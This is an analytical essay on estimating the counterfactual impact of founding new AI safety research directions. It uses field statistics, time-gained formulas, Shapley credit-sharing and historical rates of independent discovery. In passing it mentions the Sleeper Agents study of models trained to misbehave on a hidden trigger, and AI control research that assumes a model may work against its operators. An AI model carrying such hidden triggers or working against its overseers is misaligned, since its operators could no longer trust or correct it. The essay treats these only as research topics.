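# Estimating the counterfactual impact of founding a new research direction in AI safety

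## What it means to found a research direction in AI safety

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. It includes training models to refuse harmful requests, testing their capabilities before release, studying their internal workings and drafting rules for the companies that build them. People who started a new line of this research often say that without them nobody would have done it, or that somebody would have done it too late to help. These claims are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the founder, but some ways of estimating it are better than others.

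The companies that train the most capable AI models have their own safety teams. Nonprofits and university groups do much of the remaining research, and since 2023 governments have run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

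These numbers are rough. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff. One group appears twice in the technical table with different headcounts. A commenter who does safety research in academia objected that the method misses people who do the same work under another label. Another, from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. Even if the true total is two or three times higher, the field is small enough that one person's choice of problem could plausibly change what gets studied.

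Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave the nonprofit Redwood Research a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. The money available to someone who might have founded the same research direction later can therefore change a great deal within a few years, which affects any guess about what would have happened without the actual founder.

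### Directions, results and organisations

A research direction is a question and a method for working on it that several people or groups take up. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject as a discipline, and counts AI safety as one. A direction is similar but smaller, and its researchers also share a method. The method matters because nearly every direction in the field shares the question "how do we keep a powerful AI from doing harm?"

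A result is a single finding. For example, in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a hidden trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This result belongs to a research direction called model organisms, in which researchers deliberately build models with a known flaw so that they can study the flaw and test cures for it. Someone could have obtained the result without anybody else taking up the method.

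Founding a research direction is also different from founding an organisation. Learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers, began at two existing AI developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, and didn't require a new organisation.

AI control developed at Redwood, a nonprofit started in 2021. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators, and ask which checks would still stop it from doing serious damage. Redwood had a worked-out control agenda by 2023, so the same people founded an organisation first and a research direction later.

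The founder of Luthien, a small Seattle organisation in 2024 that was either a company or a future nonprofit, started it within a research direction that already existed. According to Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*, a list of groups that had just been through a London incubator, Luthien builds on Redwood's research and aims to turn it into tools that companies can deploy. That may be very useful, but a claim about Luthien's impact has to rest on something other than having started the direction.

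Founders' descriptions do not always make clear which of these has happened. TamperSec, another group on the Catalyze list, makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware and calls its field largely unexplored, with "no traction outside our organization". In the same passage, it mentions several papers from the preceding months that had pointed out the need. Other people were evidently thinking about the problem, even if none of them was building the enclosures.

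Whether someone has founded a research direction also depends on how narrowly the direction is defined. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. They want to define safety properties precisely, in advance, and then invent mechanisms that provably have them, which they distinguish from evaluation, interpretability, control and the training of current models. RESI may well be founding "cryptography-style definitions and guarantees for AI", but the British research agency ARIA was already working on "provably safe AI". McAleese lists ARIA under that heading with a start date of 2024. Any piece of work can be described so narrowly that nobody else would have done it. To estimate counterfactual impact honestly, one therefore has to fix the description at the level where the benefit lies before asking who else would have done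 the work.

### Counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, organisation or grant. For the founder of a research direction, it is V − V₀, where V is the value of how things went and V₀ is the value of how they would have gone without the founder. Papers, staff, citations and adoption by companies are all part of V, but nobody can observe V₀.

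A hypothetical nonprofit with eight researchers works for three years on a new way of testing models and publishes twenty papers, and a large developer adopts the test. If a team at that developer would otherwise have come up with the same test eighteen months later, the founders' impact depends on the value of having it eighteen months earlier, which could be large or almost nothing. Calculating that impact also means subtracting the value of what the eight researchers would otherwise have done in those three years, perhaps at the same developer. If nobody else would have thought of the test for twenty years, the impact of the same twenty papers would be far larger.

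A founder's research output can also understate their impact. If a research direction catches on, other people do most of the later work, so a founder with few publications may have changed more than someone who joined later and published a lot.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post, gives an economic reason to expect that some visible output adds very little. Safety work benefits an AI company by protecting its brand and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. The company therefore spends on safety until another dollar there returns as much as another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a charity then pays for $5 million of the same safety work, the company's next safety dollar returns less than before, so the company shifts money to capabilities until the two returns are equal again. In the simplest version of the model, the total amount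 of safety work is unchanged and the charity has saved the company $5 million.

This seems right for work whose value a company can already see. It is much less clearly right for a new direction, because a company cannot weigh the return on research that nobody there has thought of, and the equilibrium post itself exempts "more ambitious safety approaches" and policy advocacy. For a founder, the main question under this model is how long the company would have taken to notice that the work was valuable to it.

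The post also argues that safety work that prevents small, visible accidents removes warnings that might push governments to act. If so, even work that nobody else would have done could have a long-run effect of about zero. This depends on governments responding well to accidents, which is a large assumption. Even if that assumption is wrong, V₀ has to include how everybody else would have reacted. People who reason about counterfactuals often consider only whether somebody else would have written the paper.

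### How often people found things, and what becomes of them

The fullest attempt to record the field's history is a genealogy posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. It centers on a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, grants, publications and closures. The table covers 129 actors and 18 directions, and each row gives a source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler also used keyword searches to count preprints per year for 23 directions.

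The table lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most of any year, and 7 in 2025. The compiler warns against reading this drop as a collapse, because each year's count reflects both what happened and how thoroughly someone searched for events in that year.

There is good reason to take the warning seriously. The compiler took new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, very probably McAleese's. Those tables also contain seven entries for 2025, one of them a team inside Meta, and McAleese told a commenter that the curve flattened because it was only September. The genealogy's total from 2024 to mid-2026 is 31 foundings, which leaves none for the first half of 2026. Catalyze presented eleven young organisations from a single winter programme in 2024/25. Some of those had started in 2024, so they do not refute the figure of seven, but they make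 it look low. The safe reading is that people founded at least a couple of dozen organisations in 2024, and that nobody has yet counted 2025 properly.

New directions are much rarer than new organisations. The eighteen directions listed over about twenty-one years average a little under one a year, and some, such as field-building and the growth of AI capabilities, are hardly research directions in safety. Six of the fifteen technical groups that McAleese dates to 2024 work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), which was well established by then. So the typical recent founder looks more like Luthien's than Redwood's.

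The genealogy sorts research directions into three groups by how they have fared. Interpretability, AI control, and evaluations (tests of models for dangerous abilities) are rising. The number of preprints on interpretability grew from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

The mainstream has absorbed other directions. Learning from human feedback is the clearest case, growing from 25 preprints in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then it was a standard step in building commercial models, and few people thought of it as safety research. The compiler puts value learning, the attempt to have machines infer what people want, in the same group.

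The other directions have faded, though they still produce some papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, lost much of its institutional support when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its original home, turned to communications and policy in 2024. The broad philosophical study of humanity's long-run risks also shrank, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed that April.

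The preprint counts are more reliable for the shape of a trend than for its size. The compiler widened the search terms over time, which inflates some of the growth, and a phrase like "AI control" also matches unrelated engineering work. The list leans towards directions that succeeded at least for a while, because a question that one person posed and nobody took up leaves hardly any trace for any search to find.

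Research directions that AI developers have absorbed into standard practice are the most interesting for estimating impact, because their wide use is ambiguous evidence. If every developer now uses a method, its founders may have achieved a great deal, but the method may just as well have been so commercially useful that someone was bound to find it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Sceptics hold that companies and governments would have done much the same without a safety community. A company that sells AI models wants them to be reliable, and its customers prefer models whose workings they can understand, so it has its own reasons to pay for interpretability and for checks on misbehaving models. Governments respond to deepfakes and lost jobs regardless of what safety researchers tell them. The basic worry is also old. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists Norbert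 Wiener's writing on the moral consequences of automation in 1960 and I. J. Good's on an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. It also lists a 2004 book in which the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of general AI at some length, apparently without drawing on the circle around Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that dominated the subject.

Posner's book is good evidence that someone would have raised the concern anyway, but weaker evidence that someone would have founded a research direction, which also requires a way of working on the concern and people who take it up.

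Others think that several directions exist, or at least began when they did, because of a handful of people. They point to Chris Olah, who named mechanistic interpretability and did much of its early work, to Redwood's researchers for control, and to the few people who first drafted frontier safety policies, the published rules by which developers tie safeguards to what their models can do. This could be true even inside rich companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* argues that before a line of work has produced strong concrete results, a lab's decision to invest in it depends on chance: what appeals to the research leadership, and whether good researchers who care about it happen to be free. If that is right, commercial incentives explain why companies keep a direction going once it works, but explain little about who starts it or when.

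A third position is that the community mattered but probably didn't help. Ngo (2026) argues in *What Just Happened* that safety researchers tried to advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, faster than capabilities, but mostly had the opposite effect. One commenter asked what the balance between the two would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another thought that Anthropic, even if it sped up the race, had produced more good alignment work than another company in its place would have. Both objections are about V₀, which neither side in the thread estimated.

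## Turning "it would have happened anyway" into a number

Most useful research directions would probably have started eventually without their founders. The founders' main effect is then to make the direction start earlier, and V₀, the value of how things would have gone without them, depends on how long someone else would have taken to begin. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, treats this as the usual case in science. A discovery may improve life at all later times, but someone else would usually have made it eventually, so the discoverer's own contribution is temporary. He reasons the same way about farming. People took it up independently in at least five parts of the world, so in his view even the first farmers only made it start earlier.

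### Time gained

Suppose a team starts a research direction today that somebody else would otherwise have started X years from now. The direction can affect the outcome only within the next T years, the useful horizon. T might be the time until AI systems become powerful enough that mistakes are irreversible, or until a government settles its rules. The time gained is therefore X or T years, whichever is smaller.

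Nobody knows X, but one can guess at the rediscovery rate r, the chance per year that somebody else would have started, given that nobody yet had. The simplest assumption is that r stays constant, although a growing field probably pushes it up. The chance that nobody else has started by time t is then e^(−rt). A moment counts as gained if nobody else would have started by then, so adding up these chances over every moment between now and T gives the answer:

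expected time gained = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The chance that nobody else would have begun in time at all is e^(−rT). For horizons of five years and one year, the numbers are:

| Rediscovery rate r | Time gained, T = 5 | Nobody else in time, T = 5 | Time gained, T = 1 | Nobody else in time, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4.7 years | 88% | 0.99 years | 98% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 years | 61% | 0.95 years | 90% |
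| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 8% | 0.79 years | 61% |

The lowest rate is in the range that Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, takes from studies of how often rival scientists publish a result first. The highest would suit a topic on which several groups are visibly closing in. (Strictly, r is a continuous rate, so r = 0.5 means a 39% chance that somebody starts within a given year, not 50%. At low rates the difference is negligible.)

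With five years to go, the rediscovery rate matters a lot. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the time gained by more than half. With one year to go, the same change cuts it by only about a sixth. The founders cannot gain more than a year however original they are, and they lose part of that year only if somebody else turns up within it. When that happens, the other person arrives about halfway through on average, which costs the founders half a year. The expected loss is therefore roughly rT × T/2, or 0.05 years at r = 0.1 and 0.25 years at r = 0.5. (The exact loss in the second case is 0.21. The approximation gets worse as rT grows.)

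So for people who think only a year remains, the rediscovery rate matters little compared with whether a new direction can do anything useful in that year. The adoption lag also shortens T. If developers take two years to adopt a new method, an earlier start can help during only three years of a five-year horizon, and not at all within a one-year horizon.

*The significance, persistence, contingency framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) generalizes this calculation. It splits the value of an event into its value per unit of time, how long the effect lasts, and its contingency, which is the share of that duration attributable to the event. Here the contingency is the time gained divided by T, and it depends only on the product rT, so a rate of 0.1 per year over five years and a rate of 0.5 per year over one year both give a contingency of 79%.

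Time gained is the right measure for a direction that does some good every year it is used. Some directions are valuable only if they exist by a certain date, such as a test that has to be ready when a government writes its rules. For those, e^(−rT) is the better measure, and founders of fairly obvious ideas get much less credit under it. At r = 0.5 and T = 5, the founders account for 37% of the years of use, but there is only an 8% chance that the test would not have been ready in time without them.

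T is a guess. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world, and that good plans take this uncertainty seriously. Putting an average T into the formula overstates the time gained. If T is equally likely to be one year or nine, the expected time gained at r = 0.5 is 1.4 years, while using the average of five years would give 1.8. The nine-year horizon adds little because somebody else would probably have started well before the end of it.

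Uncertainty about r has the opposite effect. If r is equally likely to be 0.025 or 0.5 and T is five years, the founders gain 3.3 years on average, but using the average rate of about 0.26 gives only 2.8. A decent chance that nobody else was close to the idea can account for much of the estimate, so it is worth keeping that possibility separate instead of averaging it into a single rate.

### What a year is worth

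The next step is to multiply the time gained by the value of a year of the direction. This should be the value of its most mature year before the horizon, rather than the first year, when the founders were alone. Starting a year earlier lets the direction reach one more year of maturity by the horizon. Suppose that a direction does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second and so on up to 5 in its fifth, and that the horizon is five years. The founders' version produces 15 units. A version that starts a year later has only four years and produces 10, so the year gained is worth 5 units.

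Ord derives the same result for civilisation as a whole. If all progress happens a short time δt earlier and the end date stays fixed, humanity loses a period of length δt at today's level of value, v₀, and gains one of the same length at the final level, v₁. The change is about (v₁ − v₀)δt. A new research direction starts from nothing, so v₀ is zero and founding it δt earlier gains about v₁δt.

This assumes that a latecomer would go through the same slow early years. A later founder might catch up by having more staff and better models to experiment on. How far that is possible depends on the work's serial depth, a term Ord uses in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk. Some work has to be done in stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it much. Ord says he is least certain of this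 factor, and the business examples he knows of run to a couple of years at most. If that is typical, a well-funded latecomer could make up some of a lead, but probably not within a one-year horizon.

The same essay gives a reason to value early work less. People see distant problems poorly, so early researchers may choose the wrong problem or the wrong approach, or do something that "would have been done anyway". Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on a risk had less than a tenth of the expected value when done early as when done later. He also thought that setting a better course or getting more people involved could be worth ten times as much early on.

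Founding a research direction combines the two. The founders' own papers are specific research, but if other people follow them, the founders also change the field's course, which is more beneficial the sooner it happens. When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, which left decades in which an early guess could go wrong. If T is only a few years, founders can see the problem better and have less reason to wait.

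The value of a year can be negative, either because the direction advances capabilities more than safety, as Ngo argues has mostly happened, or because it gives companies false confidence in a weak safeguard. If each year of the direction does 2 units of harm, then at r = 0.1 and T = 5 the founders are responsible for about 8 units of harm. They are responsible for more harm if the idea was more original, because others would have taken longer to start the direction without them.

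A new research direction can also change when humanity's future ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes two cases. The end may come at a date that progress does not affect, as when the sun burns out, or progress may bring it closer, for example through a technology that destroys us soon after somebody invents it. In the second case, advancing all kinds of progress by a year reduces the total value of the future, because people reach the better years sooner but lose a year at the current level that nothing replaces.

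For a safety direction, the equivalent is a method that makes dangerous AI arrive a fixed time after the method itself. Starting it a year early would bring the danger a year sooner and give nobody more time to use the method beforehand. Few directions can be that extreme. But if each year gained makes dangerous AI arrive three months sooner, about a quarter of the benefit disappears, not counting the harm of having dangerous systems earlier.

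Forethought also points out that if only some domains advance, the others may hold them back. If someone founds a direction three years early but has to wait two years for models capable enough to study, the time gained is one year. One still has to subtract displacement, which is what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere.

### If someone else had done it differently

So far the later founder does exactly what the first one did, only later. In practice a later founder might do the work better or worse, or frame the question in another way. Suppose that the actual version of the direction is worth w per year, the later version would have been worth w′ per year, and the expected time gained is G. With the founder, the world gets wT. Without the founder, it gets w′(T − G) on average. The difference is

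wG + (w − w′)(T − G)

The first term is the earlier calculation, and the second is the effect of having one version instead of the other for the remaining years.

At r = 0.5 and T = 5, the first term is 1.8 units if w is 1. If the later version would have been 20% better, the founder's impact drops to 1.2. If it would have been half as good, the impact rises to 3.4. At r = 0.1 the same changes matter much less, because the other version would have been in use for only about one year on average. So framing matters most for directions that someone else was about to start. The founder of such a direction can claim a large impact only if they did it well.

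A founder can also do harm this way even if the direction itself isn't harmful. In the r = 0.5 case, a later version nearly 60% better than the actual one would have done as much good in its shorter time. If it were any better than that, the founder's impact would be negative.

The second term assumes that the first framing stays in place until the horizon. If the field corrects a bad start within a year, most of the effect disappears. How long such differences persist depends partly on whether later people want to change them. Ord had asked why a lasting improvement wouldn't happen later if nobody made it now. In the comments on *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the forum post in which Ord presented his chapter, MacAskill answered that later people may not want it. For example, a society run by people who care about satisfying preferences might not switch to maximising happiness,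 even if that would produce more value. Ord agreed that this kind of lock-in is a good answer, though he would count permanent, society-wide lock-in as an existential catastrophe.

Research directions are a much smaller matter, but something similar could happen to them. The first people to work on a question choose its terms, its standard tests and the examples on which newcomers train. A regulator may then write one of their definitions into a rule. Later researchers could change these choices, but many will have built careers on them.

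The best evidence that research communities can stay on different paths comes from periods when politics kept them apart. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War. During the war, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Before 1914, American papers resembled the closest papers from Germany and its allies about as much as they resembled the closest American ones. The resemblance to the German side fell year after year during the war. When the journals started to arrive normally again, it stopped falling but did not fully recover.

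The Cold War separation lasted longer. Borjas and Doran, also in Clancy's account, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow. American mathematicians worked on its subfields far less than the size of their community would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. This is good evidence that a school's founder can determine what a community studies for decades, but weaker evidence that the choice of subjects affects the total value of the work. According to Clancy, neither the number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much after the two communities came back into contact.

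None of this evidence comes from AI safety. The field's researchers mostly read the same papers, so two framings of a question would come into contact much sooner than Soviet and American probability theory did. It seems reasonable to include the second term but reduce it to zero over a few years, unless a company policy or a law has fixed the framing.

### Sharing the credit

Hardly anyone founds a research direction alone. Suppose a direction with r = 0.1 and T = 5 needed both a founder and a funder. The funder would have had no idea to pay for without the founder, who would have gone back to an ordinary job without the funding. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 3.9 years, but their combined impact is also 3.9 years, not 7.8.

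The sum can also be too low. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of roughly zero, even though calculus was worth a lot.

Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If the parties join a project one at a time, each party's contribution is the project's value just after they join minus its value just before. The Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every possible order of joining. If the founder joins first, the founder adds nothing because there is no money yet, and the funder then adds the full 3.9 years. If the funder joins first, the funder adds nothing and the founder adds the 3.9 years. Averaging the two orders gives each of them just under 2 years,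 and the same method gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, interchangeable parties must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. A party's shares in two separate projects must also add up to its share in both taken together. Sempere describes this last condition as indifference to order, since nobody can gain credit by waiting until the others have committed.

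Usually one party is easier to replace than the other. Suppose the founder could have found other funding after a year's delay. Without this funder, the founder would still have gained about 3 years, so the funder's counterfactual impact is only the first year, or 0.95 years allowing for the chance that somebody else would have started during it. The Shapley values are about 3.5 years for the founder and 0.5 for the funder.

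Jobs work in the same way. Sempere considers a post that several equally good and otherwise idle applicants could fill. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75% of the value and each applicant gets 8.3%. With seven, the shares are 87.5% and 1.8%. Sempere gives 85.7% and 2.4%, but those add up to more than 100% and are the figures for six applicants. The error doesn't affect his broader point that much of the credit for a post goes to whoever created it. This favours founders, provided that nobody else would have created a similar post.

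The Shapley value makes the difficulty of estimating V₀ worse, because it requires a value for every possible combination of parties, including those that never occurred. The answer also depends on who counts as a separate party. Sempere shows this with an invented vaccination campaign in which a charity's reminders add 500,000 vaccinations to a government's programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. A founder's share would shrink in the same way if one listed the funder's board, the university that lent the office and the company that supplied the models as separate necessary parties.

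### Which measure to use for which decision

Counterfactual impact is the right measure for somebody deciding what to do when the other parties have already made up their minds. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates a 1984 argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If two people's actions together save two lives, neither action alone would have saved anybody, and each person would have acted whatever the other did, then each should count two lives rather than one.

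A founder whose funder has irrevocably committed is in the same position. Suppose the joint project is worth 12 units and the founder could do other work alone worth 8. A founder who counted only half the project's value would compare 6 with 8, decline the project, and leave the world 4 units worse off.

The situation is different if neither has committed and the funder also has an alternative worth 8. If each takes the other's participation for granted, both compare 12 with 8 and choose the joint project. This produces 12 units in total, while their separate alternatives would have produced 16. If each instead compared a Shapley share of 6 with 8, both would choose the alternatives. They could also reach this result by discussing what to do as a pair, which is probably more practical.

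Careless use of the Shapley value can also lead a funder to waste money. Suppose that two funders are each willing to pay for the 12-unit project and only one is needed. The founder's Shapley value is then 8 and each funder's is 2. A funder seeking the largest Shapley value would choose this project over a small one worth 1 unit that nobody else would support. If the other funder is certain to pay, that choice loses the 1 unit and gains nothing. The usual defence is that the calculation should treat a settled decision as a fixed fact and exclude whoever made it from the parties. This seems right, but as Sempere notes, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact when only one undecided party is left, so the defence largely concedes that the funder should use counterfactual impact here.

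The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards, such as when awarding a prize or comparing the track records of people who worked together. A funder that adds up the counterfactual impact claimed by everyone it supports will count some of the benefit several times. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* warns that careless counterfactual reasoning can overcount or undercount a contribution and lead to worse decisions. It also calls the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about cooperation, which is too strong given the cases above. But funders adjust to what the others fund year after year, so a funder can treat fewer of the others' decisions as fixed than a single grant might suggest.

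The same holds for harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when the first release already does all the damage. Each can correctly say that the damage would have happened anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage. Zero is the relevant number for a person who cannot influence the other nine. If the ten could have agreed not to release the model, they should have considered the damage they did together.

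## How often discoveries are made twice

So far the rediscovery rate has been a guess, but the history of science offers some evidence about it. Scientists quite often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries multiples, and those made by only one person or group singletons. A founder's claim that nobody else would have done the work is probably wrong if nearly every discovery is a multiple, but at least plausible if multiples are rare.

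### The argument that somebody else always would have

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) put the number of recorded cases in the thousands. He argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. He also pointed out that engineers, lawyers, historians, Marxists and anti-Marxists had independently arrived at this idea over the previous century and a half. In *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, Scerri (2015) counts at least six discoverers of the periodic system and likewise considers simultaneous discovery the rule.

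In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". According to Brooke's summary, he explained the many singletons on record as forestalled multiples. Once one scientist publishes, the others give up or never start, so the record shows only one discoverer. Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

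This is reasonable but hard to test, because people who gave up after someone else published leave little trace. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher, is a more useful case. He left many of his discoveries unpublished, so they could not have discouraged anyone, and other scientists made many of them again. To estimate a rate of rediscovery, one would have to list every discovery in his papers and check how many others made and how long they took.

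### Why a list of examples gives no rate

Ogburn and Thomas list 150 discoveries that more than one person made independently, but they don't give the total number of discoveries these were drawn from, so their list can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Such lists also favour famous discoveries, because historians search the archives for Newton's rivals but rarely for other people who proved a minor lemma.

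If chance alone determined how many people make each discovery, we could estimate the missing denominator from the numbers of doubles (discoveries with two independent discoverers) and triples (those with three). Suppose that every discovery a field is ready for attracts m independent discoverers on average. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of doubles to triples is 3/m and the ratio of singletons to doubles is 2/m. A list with 150 doubles and 50 triples would imply that m is 1 and that the list leaves out about 300 singletons.

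The Poisson model that Merton used does not fit. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compared four collections of multiples: Merton's own 264 cases, 1,434 that the psychologist Dean Simonton gathered over a decade, 880 from a database of proteins, and 624 identified from citations. All four have a long tail, in which a few discoveries have far more discoverers than chance would produce. We therefore can't use the ratio of triples to doubles to estimate how many singletons there are.

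Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, which seems too strong. To find multiples in citation data, they took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the older work they built on, and counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same work. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church qualify because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. That example is fair, but two papers can also displace the same work for different reasons, or years apart, with the second author having read the first paper. The sample also consists only of breakthroughs, so it can't show how often ordinary work is duplicated.

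The measure of displacement can also err in the opposite direction. It rises when later authors cite a paper without the paper's own references, and falls when they cite both. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that when a paper cites another that reported the same discovery at the same time, its score falls each time later authors cite both. That one reference can move the score from its maximum to its minimum. Kim and colleagues built an alternative that compares the whole network of work leading up to a paper with the network that follows it. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous discoveries, or to a single discovery that the same authors published as two papers. Li and colleagues' method may therefore miss some of the closest pairs while including some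 that are not the same discovery.

### Studies that count the singletons too

Estimating how often discoveries are made twice requires a sample chosen without knowing which discoveries had rivals. The earliest such sample is in the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), a survey of American scientists and mathematicians. More than 60% said that somebody else had published one of their discoveries first at least once, and about a third worried that this would happen to their current work. According to Clancy, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 people in the spring of 1966, and 1.2% said that a rival had already beaten them to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project is about 2.5%.

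At 2.5% per project, a scientist needs about forty projects to reach a 63% chance of at least one such loss, the career figure Clancy reports. That is a lot of projects for a sample that presumably included many young scientists, so either the true rate is somewhat higher or people count near misses when they look back over their careers.

Structural biology has much better data. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, usually at about the time they submit a paper. The database keeps each deposit secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a rival's structure came out during that time, so the second team must have finished without seeing the first team's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and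 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

The chance that a finished project loses such a race is 2.9%. Clancy, who used an earlier draft, describes this as the share of proteins that more than one team discovered and treats it as close to Hagstrom's 2.5%. But Hagstrom's figure covers a whole project, while the 2.9% covers only the last few months and leaves out teams that lost in the year or two between collecting their data and depositing a structure. If rivals turn up at a steady rate, a 2.9% chance in two to six months corresponds to 6–16% a year, several times the rate Clancy uses.

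Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists. On average, they thought a very promising finished project had a 27% chance of losing to a rival before publication. The actual figure for comparable high-profile projects was 8%. The respondents may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap, but the gap is large, and it weakens Merton's inference that scientists' worry about being beaten reflects real competition. AI safety researchers may also sincerely overestimate the chance that others were about to do the same work, which is a reason for caution about asking them.

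The remaining studies, which Clancy also describes, give less direct evidence. Painter and colleagues tracked technical terms that first appeared in evolutionary medicine papers between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers reused. Of 3,488 terms, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers may share an author, so Clancy guesses that the true rate is 2–3%. Most of the terms came from other fields, so the study mainly measures how often two people import the same idea. This is relevant to AI safety, which also borrows many ideas from other fields, but two papers using the same term is only weak evidence that they share an idea.

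Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same parentheses, which suggests that both reported the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, or about 0.04%. The method works only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers that cite them together is available, so most papers were probably never candidates. Clancy says the rate would be significantly below 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred qualified, but it would be 3.7% at one in a hundred and 0.4% at one in ten. We can't learn much about the rate from this study without knowing the true share.

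The lowest estimates come from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of about 0.02%. That rate includes only cases in which both inventors filed, the office noticed the overlap, and the dispute reached a decision.

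Later reinvention looks more common. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, about 14% were later cited to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants only had to narrow a claim. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections defeat the application, so at most about 8% of patents are truly reinvented over a decade, or 0.8% a year. This is about forty times the interference figure from the same patent system. He calls his estimate an upper bound, but it misses inventors who searched the records first and gave up, and he doesn't put much weight on it.

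Patent data also allow a small test of Merton's forestalling. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of when it granted them, the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5–15%. So some people do stop when they learn that somebody else was first. But the reform only made publication earlier, and we can infer little from it about how many people would have started if nobody had ever published.

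### Twenty years without the discoverer

Clancy estimates how long the world would have waited for a result if its discoverer had dropped the project. Like the time-gained formula, the estimate assumes that a rival has the same chance of publishing the result each year. At 2% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 67%, and at 3% it is 54%. If the 2–3% covers a two-year project instead of a single year, these figures rise to 82% and 74%.

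The protein data change the picture when one applies the same calculation to their actual window:

| Evidence | Chance of a rival | Period it covers | Nobody repeats the work in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, 1966 | 2.5% | One to two years | 60–78% |
| Protein structures | 2.9% | Two to six months | 3–31% |
| Patents that blocked later applications | 8% | Ten years | 85% |
| Important ideas (Clancy's assumption) | 10% | One year | 12% |

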